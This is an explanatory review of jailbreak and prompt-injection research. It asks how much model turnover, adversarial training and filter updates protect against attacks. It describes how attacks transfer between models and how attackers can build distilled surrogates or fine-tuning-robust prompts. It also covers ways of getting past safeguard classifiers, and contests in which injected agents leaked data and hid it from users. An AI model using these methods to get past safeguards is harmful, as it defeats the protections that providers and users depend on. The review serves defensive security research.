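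An attack can also stop working between releases if the provider detects and blocks it. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate and deal with new jailbreaks. An attacker who needs seven hours to find another universal jailbreak is locked out for 4% of the time if the provider blocks each one a week after its first use, compared with 0.5% if each one works until the next version is released 60 days later.

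### Old versions and open weights

An old version usually remains available after its successor arrives, contrary to the estimate's assumption. Google kept Gemini 3.7 Flash available for 36 days after releasing 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic still offers Claude Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.2.

Customers need the overlap between versions to test their own software, but attackers can also use it to look for a way into the new version while they keep using the old one. If the overlap lasts a time *V*, the lockout shrinks from *r* to *r* − *V*, or to nothing if *V* is longer than *r*. Google's 36-day overlap was more than 120 times as long as a seven-hour search.

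For an attacker who can choose the version, *T* is therefore how long a snapshot stays available rather than the gap between releases. The GPT-5 snapshot that OpenAI plans to switch off on 11 December will have been available for 491 days. If a universal jailbreak took seven hours to find and nobody blocked it, the attacker would have been without one for 0.06% of that time. Anyone who uses a name such as chat-latest, which moves to each new snapshot, can't choose the version.

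An attacker who needs the newest abilities does lose something by staying on an old version. The security lab Irregular tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. An attacker who could break only Sol would miss much of that improvement, so the delay in breaking Astra matters to this attacker even while Sol remains on sale. Either model is probably good enough for someone who wants help with a phishing email.

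Attackers can also switch to another company's model. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several models if one refuses them. At the time of its tests, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost less than 1% of the estimated minimum for one that worked on Fable 5. An update to Fable would not have affected the Grok jailbreak.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit the benefit of frequent turnover the most. Their developers can't withdraw copies that people already have or fix the jailbreaks that work on them. Anyone who downloaded Gemma 3, the easiest to attack of the four generations in Mitra's study, can still run it. UK AISI notes that users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals and disable any separate filters. In 2025 it cited outside estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model can do what an attacker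 wants, replacing hosted models no longer denies the attacker that help.

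## Predicting which attacks will carry over

The estimate of protected time depends heavily on *s*, the chance that an attacker still has a working attack after a change of model. Anyone with access to both models can replay the old attacks on the new model and count how many still work. But a company choosing among ten possible replacements may want an estimate before running ten replay tests, and an attacker would like to know before an update which prompts are worth keeping.

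### Strong attacks and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for predictors of transfer in 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. (This is an earlier version of the study mentioned in connection with Gemma, which found large differences between repeated answers to one prompt.) They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack prompts, and had every model answer each prompt ten times. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one.

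The strength of an attack on a model is its mean score over the ten answers:

μ = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₀)/10.

An attack that scores 0.9 twice and 0 eight times has a strength of 0.18, while one that scores 0.6 every time has a strength of 0.6. Both count as successful, because Angell and colleagues require only one answer with a score of at least 0.5. But the steadier attack is more likely to work on another model.

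To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers recorded these numbers 80% of the way through the layers and found, for each prompt, the 100 other prompts with the closest numbers. They then compared the two models' lists of neighbours:

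similarity = |*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|.

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are the sets of links from each prompt to its neighbours in the two models. The numerator is the number of links in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Here is an example with four prompts and one neighbour for each.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model 1 | Nearest prompt in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
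| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Love poem | Birthday song | Birthday song |
| Birthday song | Love poem | Cake recipe |

The models share three of the five distinct links found in either model, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure works for models of different sizes because it uses only the lists of neighbours. It uses no harmful prompts, so it doesn't directly reflect how the models refuse.

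Angell and colleagues then tested how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target), for all 380 ordered pairs of models. Their score is the probability that an attack which succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one which failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They averaged the scores for the two directions between each pair of models, which gives 190 results.

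No pair of very similar models had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so switching to a dissimilar model doesn't guarantee that old attacks will stop working. The score rose more steadily with similarity among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large, so this trend is based on just 15 pairs.

This score measures how well someone can predict which attacks will survive, but not how many will. The score could be close to 1 even if a new model blocked 98% of an archive, as long as the surviving 2% were the strongest attacks on the old model. Counting the survivors requires a replay test. The result is still useful to attackers, who can send each saved prompt to the current version ten times to find the ones most likely to survive an update before the provider releases it.

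### Making a surrogate more like its target

Similar models usually come from the same company, so the same attacks may work on them because they had the same safety training. Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity itself makes a difference by increasing it artificially through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher).

The researchers collected the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the student on them. They also added 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. The teacher never received a harmful request. They did this for three pairs, each with a teacher and student from different model families: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

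Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma pair, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. This held for both the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and new attacks developed on the student, at every level of strength the researchers tried.

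An attacker could use this method to build a better surrogate for a hosted model. The requests wouldn't be harmful, so a filter for harmful requests wouldn't catch them, and the provider would have to notice the number of requests instead. After an update, the attacker could collect new answers and retrain the surrogate. This probably wouldn't take long, since all the experiments in the study took less than two weeks on one server with eight H200 chips. Similarity also levelled off well before the end of training, so an attacker might need far fewer than 52,000 answers.

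But the largest teacher had only 27 billion weights, and a small surrogate may not be able to imitate a leading commercial model as closely. Distillation between models of the same family barely changed their similarity, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that a student's capacity limits how similar it can become to its teacher.

### From a base model to its retrained versions

If similarity makes attacks transfer, attackers should keep more working attacks after some kinds of turnover than after others. A new safeguard classifier doesn't change the main model, so any attack that gets past the classifier should work as before. A safety update or a new snapshot trained from the same base model should inherit many of the old weaknesses, except those the provider trained against. A new generation could be very similar to the old one or very different, but its provider can measure the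 similarity because it has both sets of weights. A model from another provider should inherit the fewest weaknesses on average, though there will be exceptions, since some dissimilar pairs had high transfer scores. A service that switches between models at random should choose models that are as dissimilar as possible, so that fewer attacks work on all of them.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction about retrained models directly in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned each of eight open models in five ways, on data such as general instructions, programming tasks and school mathematics. They then developed attacks on the original models and tried them unchanged on the fine-tuned versions.

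GCG, which uses a model's weights to change a prompt token by token, produced attacks that transferred better from a model's own base than from unrelated models. But on average across the eight models, GCG prompts made on the base succeeded only 22% of the time on its fine-tuned versions, compared with 50% when GCG attacked those versions directly. AutoDAN, an automated method that rewords human-written jailbreaks into fluent text, kept more of its effect, succeeding 37% of the time when transferred and 60% when used directly.

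Tan and colleagues then built an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacker makes several fine-tuned copies of the base model and checks which prompts work on them. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to predict this from the base model's representations, and uses it to steer the search for new prompts towards those likely to transfer. These prompts succeeded between 63% and 89% of the time on fine-tuned versions the attacker had never queried. For all eight models, this was better than running GCG directly on the fine-tuned versions.

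Further changes to the fine-tuned models had only a modest effect. Extra training on human preferences lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data lowered it by 3 to 16 points on the four models for which the study reports this effect. Storing the weights at lower precision, as operators often do to save money, made little difference.

Starting from an unrelated base model usually weakened the attack, but it still often succeeded more than 60% of the time. All the models in the study had between 7 and 13 billion weights and are now old. They may share more weaknesses than current commercial models do.

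The study also includes a defence that resembles re-keying. Before fine-tuning, the company uses a secret key to rearrange and rescale the base model's weights without changing any of its answers. Fine-tuning then produces a model that has less in common with the public base. This cut the new attack's success rate to between 18% and 31% on four models, and attackers who guessed keys at random did little better. Applying the key without fine-tuning afterwards would not help, because the model would still answer every prompt as before.

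These results apply most directly to services built on open models, since attackers can download the base model. They probably overstate how well attacks carry over when a provider retrains a model specifically to resist them, which Tan and colleagues didn't do in their main tests. When OpenAI did this kind of retraining with Astra, very few of the old biology prompts still worked.

Models of the same generation don't always share weaknesses either. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined why attacks made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 often fail on the 13-billion-parameter version. They removed parts of an attack prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's interpretation of the request's intent. In their example, the text GCG added accounted for 63% of the total effect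 on the smaller model but only 35% on the larger one, where the harmful words had more influence. For the text PAIR added, the share fell from 67% to 43%.

Swapping the two halves of GCG's added text reduced GCG's share from 63% to 40% on the model the text was made for. Lin and colleagues conclude that these attacks are overfitted, meaning they depend on the exact weights of one model. A customer may therefore also break some attacks by moving to a smaller or larger model of the same generation, though the detailed example covers only one request.

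### Which kinds of attack transfer

Chu and colleagues compared nine automated attack methods by generating prompts on Vicuna, a small open model, and sending them to seven other models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three generations of Llama. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact success rates.

| Method | How it makes a prompt | Success on Vicuna | Average on seven other models |
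|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Adds text found by random search to a human-written template | 100% | 60% |
| TAP | Has another model try several lines of rewriting | 74% | 52% |
| AutoDAN | Rewords human-written jailbreaks | 98% | 51% |
| DrAttack | Splits a request into harmless-looking parts | 85% | 43% |
| PAIR | Has another model rewrite the prompt step by step | 76% | 38% |
| GPTFuzz | Makes random changes to human-written jailbreaks | 79% | 36% |
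| AdvPrompter | Trains a model to write added text | 58% | 35% |
| GCG | Adds text chosen token by token using the weights | 87% | 34% |
| COLD | Adds text found by a related search using the weights | 50% | 30% |
| No attack | Sends the plain question | 52% | 39% |

GCG and COLD did worst on the other models, where they were less effective on average than asking the questions plainly. Chu and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer through their meaning more than through particular tokens. LAA fits this explanation despite its random search, because any model can interpret its template. But PAIR and GPTFuzz also work through meaning and did only slightly better than GCG, so meaning alone isn't enough to make an attack transfer well.

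The overall averages greatly understate how useful the transferred attacks were for requests that the models normally refused. Compared with plain questions, the attacks raised the share of requests answered from 3% to 24% for illegal activities and from 4% to 23% for disinformation. For political activities, the models already answered 84% of plain questions, and the attacks lowered this to 73%.

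Transferred attacks succeeded an average of 28% of the time on each of the three Llama models, below the rate for plain questions, probably because these models detect many jailbreaks. One popular human-written prompt worked 99% of the time on both Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and 62% of the time on GPT-4, but never on Llama 3.1. An attack that works on many models is likely to become well known, which makes it easier for providers to train against.

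Some attacks become more effective when a more capable model replaces a weaker one. Translating questions into Zulu worked 18% of the time on Vicuna and 76% on GPT-4, because Vicuna often couldn't understand the questions. The success rate of a method that combines encoding with instructions about how to answer rose from 13% to 74%. An attacker therefore has reason to keep some failed prompts, and a defender who replays only the attacks that worked on the old model will miss these new weaknesses.

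### Replaying attacks from public competitions

The largest recent tests of transfer come from competitions in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to read email or make purchases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, using direct requests and prompt injection. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded.

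The organisers replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Attacks transferred well between models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Some also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been part of the contest. One template, with only the harmful task changed, lost little of its effectiveness when Google moved to a new generation. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the scenarios and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 50%.

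*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which covered only prompt injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others.

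How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models.

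The rates for Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks, so they could be off by about 15 percentage points. Participants could also reuse an idea that had worked on one model against others, which may make attacks seem to transfer more easily. But the gap between 0% and 44% is too large for either problem to explain.

Whether the new model is more or less resistant than the old one can therefore matter more than the fact that the model changed. If a customer moves from a very resistant model to a cheaper, weaker one, many of the old attacks will probably keep working. A move in the other direction could stop nearly all of them.

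The replays also include one change of generation, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attacks succeeded 45% of the time, to Gemini 3 Pro, where they succeeded 16% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the newer model, because some of the attacks had been chosen for their success on the older one. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again, the older model's rate on the remaining attacks would be 36%, more than twice the newer model's rate on the full set. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more resistant, but more than 400 of the attacks still worked on it unchanged.

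Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, although attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least 50% of the time. Some of the failures on models other than the original target were therefore probably due to chance rather than the change of model.

Because some attacks transfer to weaker models, defenders can also use those models to detect attacks. Cai and colleagues tested attacks made for three large models on six very small ones, with 125 million to 1 billion weights. Transfer rates varied widely, but the small models gave some unsafe answers to many of the attacks and almost none to harmless prompts. Cai and colleagues therefore had a small model generate 20 answers to each prompt and blocked the prompt if a filter classified more than 15% of them as unsafe.

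This reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN, compared with the same filter reading only the prompt. The small models have little safety training, so they may have answered many of these requests even without an attack. That wouldn't make the filter less useful, and a provider could probably keep it when replacing the main model.

### Estimating a new model's resistance from a few answers

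The contests suggest that a forecast should account for the new model's general resistance to attack. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to estimate that resistance without a full test, using 82 models from 24 providers and 2,622 prompts. Unlike Angell and colleagues' similarity measure, this method needs only the models' answers, so customers can use it on commercial models.

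In this method, researchers ask every model the same questions and convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Models that give similar answers get similar numbers. Researchers can then predict a new model's attack success rate from the rates already measured on the models most similar to it. Harmless questions worked about as well for this as a typical category of harmful ones.

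With 50 questions, about 2% of the full test, Helm and colleagues identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. This version of the method combined the map with the new model's own success rate on the 50 questions. The model's own result had a weight of only 17% with one question but 84% with 50, so the map contributed most when there were very few questions. A company that can send 50 attack prompts to a candidate model therefore gains little from the map.

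After five questions, the combined method also did better than assuming that a new model would be as vulnerable as others from the same provider, so the provider is only a rough guide to how a replacement will behave.

The 0.94 figure is based on counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it describes how well the method predicts the non-refusal rate. Success rates from a judge model that checked for harm followed a similar order across models, with a correlation of 0.86. The method also predicts results only for a fixed set of attacks. It doesn't show which of an attacker's saved prompts will still work or how quickly someone could find new ones.

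Sending 50 questions to each of ten possible replacements could still save a customer a lot of testing, since it takes 500 requests, compared with 26,220 for the full set. The customer could then run a proper replay test, along with fresh attacks, on the two or three that seem most resistant.

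## Telling the effect of change from the effect of better safeguards

A replay test can show that old attacks fail on a new model, but not why. The new model may react differently to their exact wording just because its weights are different. The provider may also have trained it to refuse those attacks, or put a new filter in front of it. Most before-and-after figures don't separate these causes. For example, old prompts became much less successful on GPT-3.5 during 2023, but OpenAI was probably also doing safety work on the model. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how much of the drop came from the change of model itself.

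Anyone deciding whether to count turnover as a defence needs to know why old attacks failed on the new model. If a new filter stopped them, the provider could have got the same protection by adding the filter to the old model. If they failed because the weights changed, the protection came from turnover itself, which probably also broke some attacks the provider had never seen.

### A comparison of four versions

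To separate the causes, a tester would run the same attacks against four versions of a service. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Old safeguards only | New safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 15% |
| Retrained model | 40% | 10% |

The retrained model in the left-hand column keeps the old safety training and gets no new safety data. The provider changes something else, such as the general training data or the random numbers that training starts from.

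An ordinary before-and-after test compares only the 60% with the 10%, a fall of 50 percentage points. The full table shows that the new safeguards alone would have produced 45 of those points on the old model. Retraining lowers the rate by 20 points on its own, but by only 5 once the new safeguards are in place, because both stop many of the same attacks. A provider that plans to add the safeguards anyway should credit turnover with 5 points.

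The tester should fill in the table once with replayed attacks and once with fresh ones. Splitting the right-hand column in two would also separate the effect of new safety training from that of new filters.

Nobody appears to have published all four results for one service. Tan and colleagues nearly filled in the bottom row when they fine-tuned small open models with and without safety examples. On models fine-tuned with ordinary data, old GCG prompts worked less than half as often as fresh ones. This suggests that change alone can break many prompts tuned to the old weights while leaving the model easy to attack with new ones. Adding safety examples had a modest further effect, but the researchers didn't train an otherwise unchanged model on the same examples, so the top-right result is missing.

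### Adversarial training on Gemini

Google DeepMind came closest to this comparison for a commercial model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that reads a user's email or calendar. The attacker hides instructions in a message or an invitation, and succeeds if the agent sends the user's private information, such as a passport number, where the attacker can read it.

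Google prepared Gemini 2.5 for this with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks paired with the right responses. The researchers wrote many realistic conversations involving different tools and kinds of private data, then used automated searches to produce thousands of injections that worked. To get good responses, they gave the model a written warning not to expose private information and kept the answers in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. Training on these answers taught the new model to behave as if it had been given the warning.

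The table shows how often TAP, the automated search described earlier, succeeded in the calendar test. The researchers ran it afresh against each version.

| | No warning | Warning added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with adversarial training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The written warning lowered the success rate by almost 90 points on either model. Moving to a new generation that Google had trained against such attacks lowered it by about 5 points. Each figure is for the best single attack that the search found, so luck could explain much of the smaller difference. The warning could also stop the agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

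This comparison is still incomplete because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in both its general training and its adversarial training, and Google didn't report results for a version without the adversarial training. Shi and colleagues report that Google had been attacking successive Gemini models since early 2024. The models' abilities improved dramatically over that time, but their resistance to prompt injection did not improve to match, and models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability offset some of the benefit of its adversarial training. If so, replacing Gemini 2.0 with a version of 2.5 that lacked this training would have done little or nothing to stop fresh attacks.

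TAP's calendar attacks were also the worst case for the new model. Here are the success rates for all three automated searches, again run from scratch on each model.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

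Attack success fell by 47 points on average. The fall was largest for Beam Search, which adds strings of random tokens, and smaller for the two methods that write ordinary language. Google had used the email tool in training but not the calendar tool. TAP did much better on the calendar than on email, as expected if the training was partly specific to the tools it covered. But the other two searches lost more of their success on the calendar than on email.

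If the researchers had only replayed old attacks, Gemini 2.5 would have looked much more secure than it did against new ones. When they sent it 1,799 prompts containing injections made for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But TAP needed only 2,160 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0. A highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10 to make.

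Adversarial training has failed more completely elsewhere. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences was a model trained on known injections. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

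### Repairing a filter from a few examples

Experiments on filters avoid part of the confusion because researchers can update a filter without changing the main model. Any improvement must then come from the new safeguard.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few attacks. They showed the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers tried five ways of using this material, from writing text-matching rules to retraining the filter.

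Retraining worked best, cutting the success of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold on average across three main models. It cut the success of altered versions, such as those with a different cipher or an extra layer of disguise, more than 15-fold. Including the variations lowered the average success rate across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%. The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests close to their previous level. Text-matching rules also stopped most attacks of the same kind, but did noticeably worse against altered ones.

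These models are now old, but companies have begun to use the approach. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated its commercial filter this way since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then takes about five hours to write training data, three to check it and six to retrain the filter. Two of the six updates described in detail needed another eight hours of training, so updates took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language for which little training data exists.

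The updates also reduced false alarms. Sangfor's original filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but only because it blocked most role-play prompts, including 66.9% of the harmless ones. The retrained filter caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

However, each update helped mainly against the threat it targeted. Ming and colleagues score the filter from 0 to 100, deducting points for missed attacks and false alarms. On requests disguised as mathematics, the original filter scored 58. Five updates aimed at other threats raised that score only to 69, and the sixth, aimed at these disguised requests, raised it to 97. The gains lasted, though, because Sangfor retrains the filter on all the earlier examples with each update.

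None of these results shows what happens when attackers respond to the repair. *Rapid Response* tested altered attacks, but they were not designed to beat the updated filter. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a filter that had cut a fixed attack's success rate almost to zero failed about one time in three once the attacker adapted to it.

Further updates can shorten the time an attack keeps working. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system that writes new detection rules against prompt injection as attacks appear. Its developers let an attacker rewrite 113 blocked injections, with up to five tries each and a yes-or-no answer after every try. In 50 cases the rule matched text that the attacker needed to reach the original target, so no rewording could help. The attacker got some of the others through until the next update stopped them.

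Frequent updates also give attackers a new target. An attacker could submit fake examples that train a filter to block harmless text or let real attacks through. For this reason, *CAITLYN* requires a human expert to check any rule that customers share with one another, and Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat before retraining.

### Why a filter can teach itself

Human checking becomes expensive if a filter needs weekly updates. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) asked in *JailbreaksOverTime* whether a filter could label its own training data instead.

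The researchers assembled 19,650 harmless requests and about 3,900 jailbreaks dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests come from real conversations with a chatbot, but most of the jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten each day, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes. They added about 900 more from online forums, and paired nearly all the templates with harmful requests from other collections.

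A detector trained only on the first month of data got steadily worse, missing 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers also retrained it every week on everything it had seen, treating its own past verdicts as correct. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better.

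This works because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose this week's most popular jailbreak is a reworded version of last week's. The detector still labels it correctly, with slightly lower confidence, and retraining raises its confidence on the new wording. Next week's version again differs only slightly. A detector that wasn't retrained after the first month has to handle all the accumulated changes at once.

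The method stops helping when the gaps between retraining rounds are too long. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, almost the same share as with no retraining. It also did badly on kinds of attack missing from its data. Of the automated attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN.

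Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor to find such attacks without relying on the prompt's appearance. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks, but it raises false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, so it is better suited to alerting staff than to blocking users.

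The slow change may partly reflect how the researchers built the data. The simulated jailbreaks reuse each of the 76 templates about 40 times on average, and the researchers assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. Attackers who did know could change their prompts abruptly or try to corrupt the labels. Turnover could also speed up the change. The researchers think successful jailbreaks evolved in 2023 partly because providers were training their models to refuse the existing ones. A provider that updates its main model more often may therefore have to retrain its filter more often.

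### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

The filters described so far learn mainly from attacks that someone has already used. Anthropic instead starts from a written list of what its models may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model turns this list into thousands of example conversations, adding translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a new kind of harm, Anthropic changes the list and generates new examples.

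Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first version of the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak for the ten forbidden questions about weapons. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version cut the success rate of a separate set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model did alone and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

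Sharma and colleagues also separated the effect of safety training from that of the classifiers by sending the same sample of the testers' prompts to several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the prompt classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The testers had written these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by making the questions milder, which probably left the safety-trained model with less to refuse. Even so, most before-and-after figures lack this kind of comparison, in which the prompts stay the same and only the safeguards change.

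By 2026, testers had found ways to beat the original design, such as getting the model to answer in a code that makes no sense without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, they then added a cheaper first check that screens everything and sends only what looks suspicious to the classifier. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal numbers as it writes.

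The table compares the researchers' own build of the 2025 design with its successors. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Main model protected | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
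| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then full classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier and probe together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The main model changed along with the safeguards, a problem the comparison of four versions would solve. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the results much, because earlier work had found that the classifier matters more than the model behind it. Only the two middle rows share a main model. Between them, the classifiers' compute use fell by a factor of 5.4 while the jailbreak rate stayed the same, although the testers' questions and rewards had also changed.

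The counts are also small. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the 2025 design and one in 198,000 against the final version. If the final version were no better than the 2025 design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the final version uses less computing is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the programme found some for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated search has since got past an even later Anthropic classifier in most attempts.

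The provider also has to train a new probe each time it replaces the main model, because the internal numbers that a probe reads mean something different in the new model. A separate classifier can stay in place through such a change.

### Repairing or replacing

A provider that learns of a new attack can repair the filter, train the main model to resist the attack, or wait for a new model on which the attack happens to fail.

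| Kind of update | What it removes | Time to deploy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a filter on observed attacks | Those attacks and close variations | About a day at Sangfor, after staff notice the attack and before release checks | New kinds of attack, or attackers who study the filter |
| Adversarial training of the main model | Many attacks that resemble the training examples | Usually the next version, so weeks or months | Fresh attacks made for the new version |
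| Replacing the model without new safety data | Prompts that depend on the old weights | Weeks or months | General strategies still work, and the new model may be weaker |

Repairing the filter is usually a better response to a known attack than replacing the model. It is faster, it leaves the main model's behaviour unchanged, and the provider can check that it worked. The repair also applies to every version behind the same filter, while a new model does not protect customers who stay on the old one or stop attackers who keep using it.

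Rapid repair helps only if the provider finds out about the attack in time. Peng and colleagues point out that it suits harms that need many exchanges with a model, because the provider has a chance to step in before the attacker finishes. The repair comes too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

Replacing a model, unlike repairing it, can break attacks the provider doesn't know about. An attacker who keeps a prompt private and rarely uses it gives the provider little to train a filter on, but the prompt may still stop working when the weights change. To measure this benefit, testers could keep a set of working attacks secret from the provider, then replay them on the old and new models with the same filter in front of both. If the secret attacks failed about as often as the ones the provider had trained against, much of the improvement would come from the model change itself.

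## Switching between models on purpose

Ordinary turnover hinders attackers only as a side effect, but some researchers have designed systems that change specifically to defeat attacks. Their results suggest what turnover could achieve if a provider chose how often to change its model and how different each new one was.

### Repeating a single mistake

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued for machine-learning models that keep changing while people use them. Security researchers at the time mainly studied image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "airplane", and measured the average rate at which altered pictures fooled them. Goodfellow pointed out that a real attacker doesn't care about the average, because the attacker can try pictures until one fools the classifier and then keep sending it.

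If a classifier gets a share *r* of pictures wrong, the attacker needs 1/*r* tries on average to find a mistake. Over *m* tries, the error rate becomes

(*m* − 1/*r*)/*m*.

If a classifier is wrong 2% of the time, an attacker can expect to find a mistake after about 50 tries. If the attacker repeats that input for the rest of 10,000 tries, the classifier is wrong 99.5% of the time. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, which may be impossible for many tasks. Someone who reuses a saved jailbreak exploits a language model in the same way.

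Making a fixed model's answers random helps less than one might expect. The attacker has to track how often each picture fools the model, but can then keep using the most effective one. Goodfellow showed that if the right answer isn't the model's most likely answer for even one picture, the attacker can eventually cause errors at least half the time.

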